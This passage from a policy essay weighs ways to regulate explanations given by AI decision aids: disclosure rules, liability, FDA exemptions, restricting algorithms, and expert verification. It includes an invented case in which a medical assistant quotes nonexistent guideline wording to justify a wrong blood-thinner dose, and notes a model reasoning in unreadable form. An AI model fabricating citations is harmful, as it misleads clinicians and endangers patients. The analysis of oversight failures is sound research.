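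The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried something similar in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing, but required a list of concerns about the program to accompany the scores. It also said that the scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this gave judges contradictory guidance. If a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to show it. Like any general disclaimer, the warning also couldn't help a judge identify which scores were wrong.

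The main objection to prescribing one form of explanation is that the best form depends on the task and the reader. Rationales helped people with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, and citations seemed to help lay people but mislead physicians. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that legal decisions need justifications that people can contest, so feature weights aren't enough. Lawmakers could write separate rules for each profession, but they would need good evidence for each.

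Rules about form can also go out of date quickly. A rule requiring companies to show reasoning traces might have seemed sensible in 2025, but it would do less good with GPT-6 Astra, which does more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. A mandatory confidence figure could do harm if the model were overconfident.

A rule that requires a result would last longer than one that prescribes the form of an explanation. For example, a law could ban companies from displaying a confidence figure unless they can show that it matches the AI's accuracy on the kind of question the user is asking. This law would apply to any model, and companies could still choose not to display a figure.

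A general duty to explain could increase overreliance, as explanations did among the medical students in Khanna's study when the AI was wrong. But lawmakers can give rejected loan applicants the right to an explanation without requiring the bank to show one to the loan officer before the decision.

In the United States, limits on wording also raise free-speech questions. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to state an AI's measured error rate has a fair chance of passing a similar test. A ban on "persuasive" rationales would be harder to defend, because regulators would have to judge the style of truthful statements. It might also fail to protect people, since neutral rationales also made Marusich's participants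 follow the AI more often. How far free-speech protection extends to text written by a model is still contested.

### Relying on deception law and liability

If companies are liable for harm their explanations cause, regulators do not need to choose a form in advance. Companies then have a reason to find out which explanations mislead people, and they can change them whenever the model changes. Deception law covers false statements about the product, such as inflated confidence figures, even before anyone is hurt.

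Shiyi Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, proposes that a medical AI developer's liability increase as the system operates with less meaningful human review. When a doctor must approve each recommendation, the developer would share liability if the output was wrong in a potentially harmful way, it included deceptive support such as an invented citation, and the doctor had no practical way to check it. Developers could gain some protection by disclosing limitations, building in safeguards and keeping audit records.

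American law currently makes such claims difficult. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer must warn the prescribing doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor is supposed to be able to judge the risks. Xu argues that the doctrine doesn't suit a language model that invents evidence, since the developer can detect the problem more easily than a busy doctor can. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but the Commission listed a separate directive on AI liability for withdrawal in 2025.

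Xu wants liability to complement regulation. Liability alone would leave a serious problem of proof, because a patient may never learn that a rationale persuaded the doctor, and a court would have the same trouble proving automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. Audit records could help by storing what the AI wrote and what the doctor opened and decided.

Those records would need careful interpretation. In one of Xu's scenarios, clinicians accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" classifications over a year, and Xu treats this as a sign that the chatbot is effectively working alone. But that rate might be reasonable if 99% of the classifications were right. A court would need to know how many of the wrong ones the clinicians accepted.

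Liability could also lead developers to fill explanations with warnings, because they are more likely to face a claim for a confident mistake than for a correct answer that sounded too doubtful to follow. Xu's protection for developers would reduce this problem only if the required safeguards included measuring how often users reject right answers.

### Leaving the form to designers

A design team can test two explanations this month and replace the worse one next month, while a legislature may take years to change a rule. Leaving the form of explanations to designers also lets a hospital use annotations for brain scans and tables for drug doses. Standards bodies could specify how to test explanations without prescribing their form.

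Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues against treating AI as a medical device when it only helps clinicians make decisions, according to HealthExec's *Gottlieb*. He was responding to 2022 guidance that made exemption harder to get, partly because the FDA worried that doctors would defer to software when they were short of time or unsure of their own judgement. His argument is about device status, but accepting it would leave developers much freer to design explanations as they like.

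The objection is that designers work for companies that want people to use the product, and users can give higher ratings to a rationale that hides mistakes. Industry can also influence standards, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. A standard that required companies to publish how many right and wrong answers people accept would let customers compare products, but only if the companies used cases of similar difficulty.

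### Restricting the AI itself

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence shows people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the policies also make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift the blame to frontline staff. For example, after police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the human investigation, even though the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

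Later work raises similar doubts. EDPS (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person doesn't by itself produce better outcomes. One of the assumptions it examines is that explainable AI improves oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) suggests that oversight may get worse over time. For example, a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts may lose the judgement that comes from drafting them.

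In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty using the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes or no and their mistakes are independent, then among 1,000 patients the AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 180 cases, and the reverse in 80. The doctor's overrides improve on the AI alone only if, when the two disagree, the doctor is more than 2.25 times (180/80) as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

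In Berger's datasets, people who disagreed with the AI rejected 80% of its wrong advice and 66% of its right advice, a ratio of only about 1.2. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows that an explanation would have to make the doctor much better at choosing when to override the AI, which greater caution alone wouldn't do.

Green doesn't want to ban every algorithm. He would forbid some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, he considers how far a decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

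| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

Green's proposal would require a government agency to justify its choice with evidence, including experiments with the people who will use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the choice. Like Walter, Green wants tests, but he assumes that oversight fails until the agency proves otherwise, and he would reject some algorithms even if people could oversee them perfectly.

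The main objection is that oversight sometimes works. Annotations on brain scans reduced underreliance, and highlighted routes helped people catch mistakes in large mazes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for predicting crime, but checking a cited dose can be much easier than working out the treatment. Restricting an AI also does harm when people make more mistakes without it.

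### Moving from explanation to verification

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should verify an AI's outputs instead of trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations. They compare AI to prescription drugs, which patients take without understanding the pharmacology because they trust the professionals who do. Under their proposal, expert panels would test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs under controlled conditions. Developers would keep audit trails, and other experts could challenge the results.

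Many post-hoc methods explain a complex model through a second, simpler one. As part of their case, Afroogh and colleagues argue that this approach is either unnecessary or endless. If the second model describes the first completely and faithfully, people can understand the first model and don't need a separate explainer. If it doesn't, a third model has to explain the differences between them, and a fourth may have to explain the third.

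This argument holds only if an explanation must be complete to be useful, but the routes in the maze studies were useful though incomplete. The argument is a good reason to distrust claims that an explanation fully reveals a model's reasoning, but not to remove evidence that helps someone check an answer.

They also answer the suggestion that experts could check the explanations. They argue that if an explanation misrepresents the model, an expert's approval just gives the mistake more authority. This is a fair point about explanations of the model's inner workings, but it doesn't apply to a calculation or source that the expert can check independently.

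Certification has its own limit, because a doctor can't tell from an overall accuracy rate which answers are wrong. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify recommendations as well as whole systems, and those experts will need something to check. Regulators may therefore do better to require evidence for the answer than an account of the model. For AI agents that use several tools, that evidence could include a log of every action, because a written summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

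### A diagnostic assistant that explains itself

Suppose an American company sells an assistant that reads doctors' notes and individual test results, then suggests a diagnosis and treatment. It gives reasons with citations and meets all four FDA criteria for software that isn't a medical device. If it showed only the answer and a well-calibrated confidence figure, it would probably fail the fourth criterion, because doctors couldn't review the basis for the recommendation. The company could then face device regulation even if doctors caught more mistakes with the simpler display.

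The exemption rewards the company for adding an explanation, whatever effect the explanation has. The FDA describes exempt software as giving enough information "so that the user does not rely primarily on" its recommendations. That assumes the information reduces reliance, but citations may not. The company also has little reason to run a trial, because a bad result could weaken its claim that doctors review the recommendations independently.

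Xu doubts that a language model can meet the fourth criterion, since the rationale it gives isn't its actual reasoning and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The citation problem is more serious here, because a doctor can review the medical evidence for a dose without knowing how the model computed it, but only if the evidence is real.

Xu gives an invented case of an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 mg/dL. The AI recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and quotes guideline wording that doesn't exist. The drug's label calls for 2.5 mg if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5. This patient meets all three. A hurried doctor approves the higher dose, and the patient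 has a severe bleed.

A mandatory trial would show how often the rationale led doctors to approve mistakes like this. Suppose the assistant is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and adding the rationale raises the share of right answers that doctors accept from 85% to 93% and the share of wrong answers they accept from 60% to 75%. Doctors then accept 72 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so the rationale does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Even with a perfect trial, the regulator would have to weigh a bleed against a stroke that the right treatment would have prevented.

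A rule about form could require explanations to show the three conditions beside the patient's values, which would make this mistake obvious. That layout would help little with a diagnosis based on a vague pattern of symptoms. A confidence figure might not have helped, because it could have been high even for the wrong dose.

Under Xu's liability scheme, the company would probably share responsibility for the bleed if the doctor had no practical way to check the rationale. The company could reply that the doctor only needed to compare three numbers with the drug's label. Gottlieb's approach would keep the assistant exempt and get it to doctors sooner, which would help patients if doctors miss many treatments it would suggest.

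Green's grid suggests a simpler solution for the dose. The rule needs almost no discretion, so an ordinary program could apply it reliably, and nobody would have to oversee a language model's explanation of it. The diagnosis may need a doctor's judgement, in which case the hospital should have evidence that the assistant improves that judgement. Afroogh and colleagues' approach would add expert testing before release and a record of the assistant's later mistakes.

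In the EU, the assistant wouldn't be exempt from medical device rules just because it explains its answers. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reports that software informing diagnosis or treatment is a class IIa medical device by default, and is in a higher class if a mistake could cause serious deterioration or death. Developers therefore don't have the American incentive to add a rationale, but the classification depends on the software's intended use, not on how much doctors actually defer to it.

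The United States could deal with a harmful explanation without a new law. The health secretary can remove a product's exemption, after notice and a comment period, by finding that the product is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A trial showing that the explanation makes doctors accept dangerous mistakes more often could support such a finding. A modest reform would make the company run that trial, or at least report serious mistakes that doctors accepted, as a condition of keeping the exemption.

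### Facts that would settle the disagreements

Some of the dispute is about values, such as whether police should use facial recognition even if it works. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers and regulators could collect.

| Disagreement | What to find out | How the answer would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to require trials before deployment | Whether trial results predict how many mistakes staff accept after six months of normal work | If they do, require trials. If they don't, put the money into monitoring. |
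| Whether to prescribe a form | Whether one form reduces accepted mistakes across many tasks and several generations of models | If it does, prescribe it. If it doesn't, leave the form to designers and standardise the tests. |
| Whether liability is enough | Whether companies that face claims produce explanations that help users reject wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones | If they don't, add rules that apply before anyone is harmed. |
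| Whether to exempt medical software that explains itself | Whether doctors accept more dangerous mistakes with the explanation than without it | If they do, stop treating the explanation as a reason for exemption. |
| Whether to restrict the AI | Whether people with the AI do better in that job than people alone or the AI alone | If they don't, let whichever does better decide alone, unless the decision needs human discretion. |
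| Whether verification should replace explanation | Whether experts catch more of a certified AI's remaining mistakes when they see an explanation as well as its track record | If they do, keep the explanation. If they don't, certify and monitor the AI without it. |
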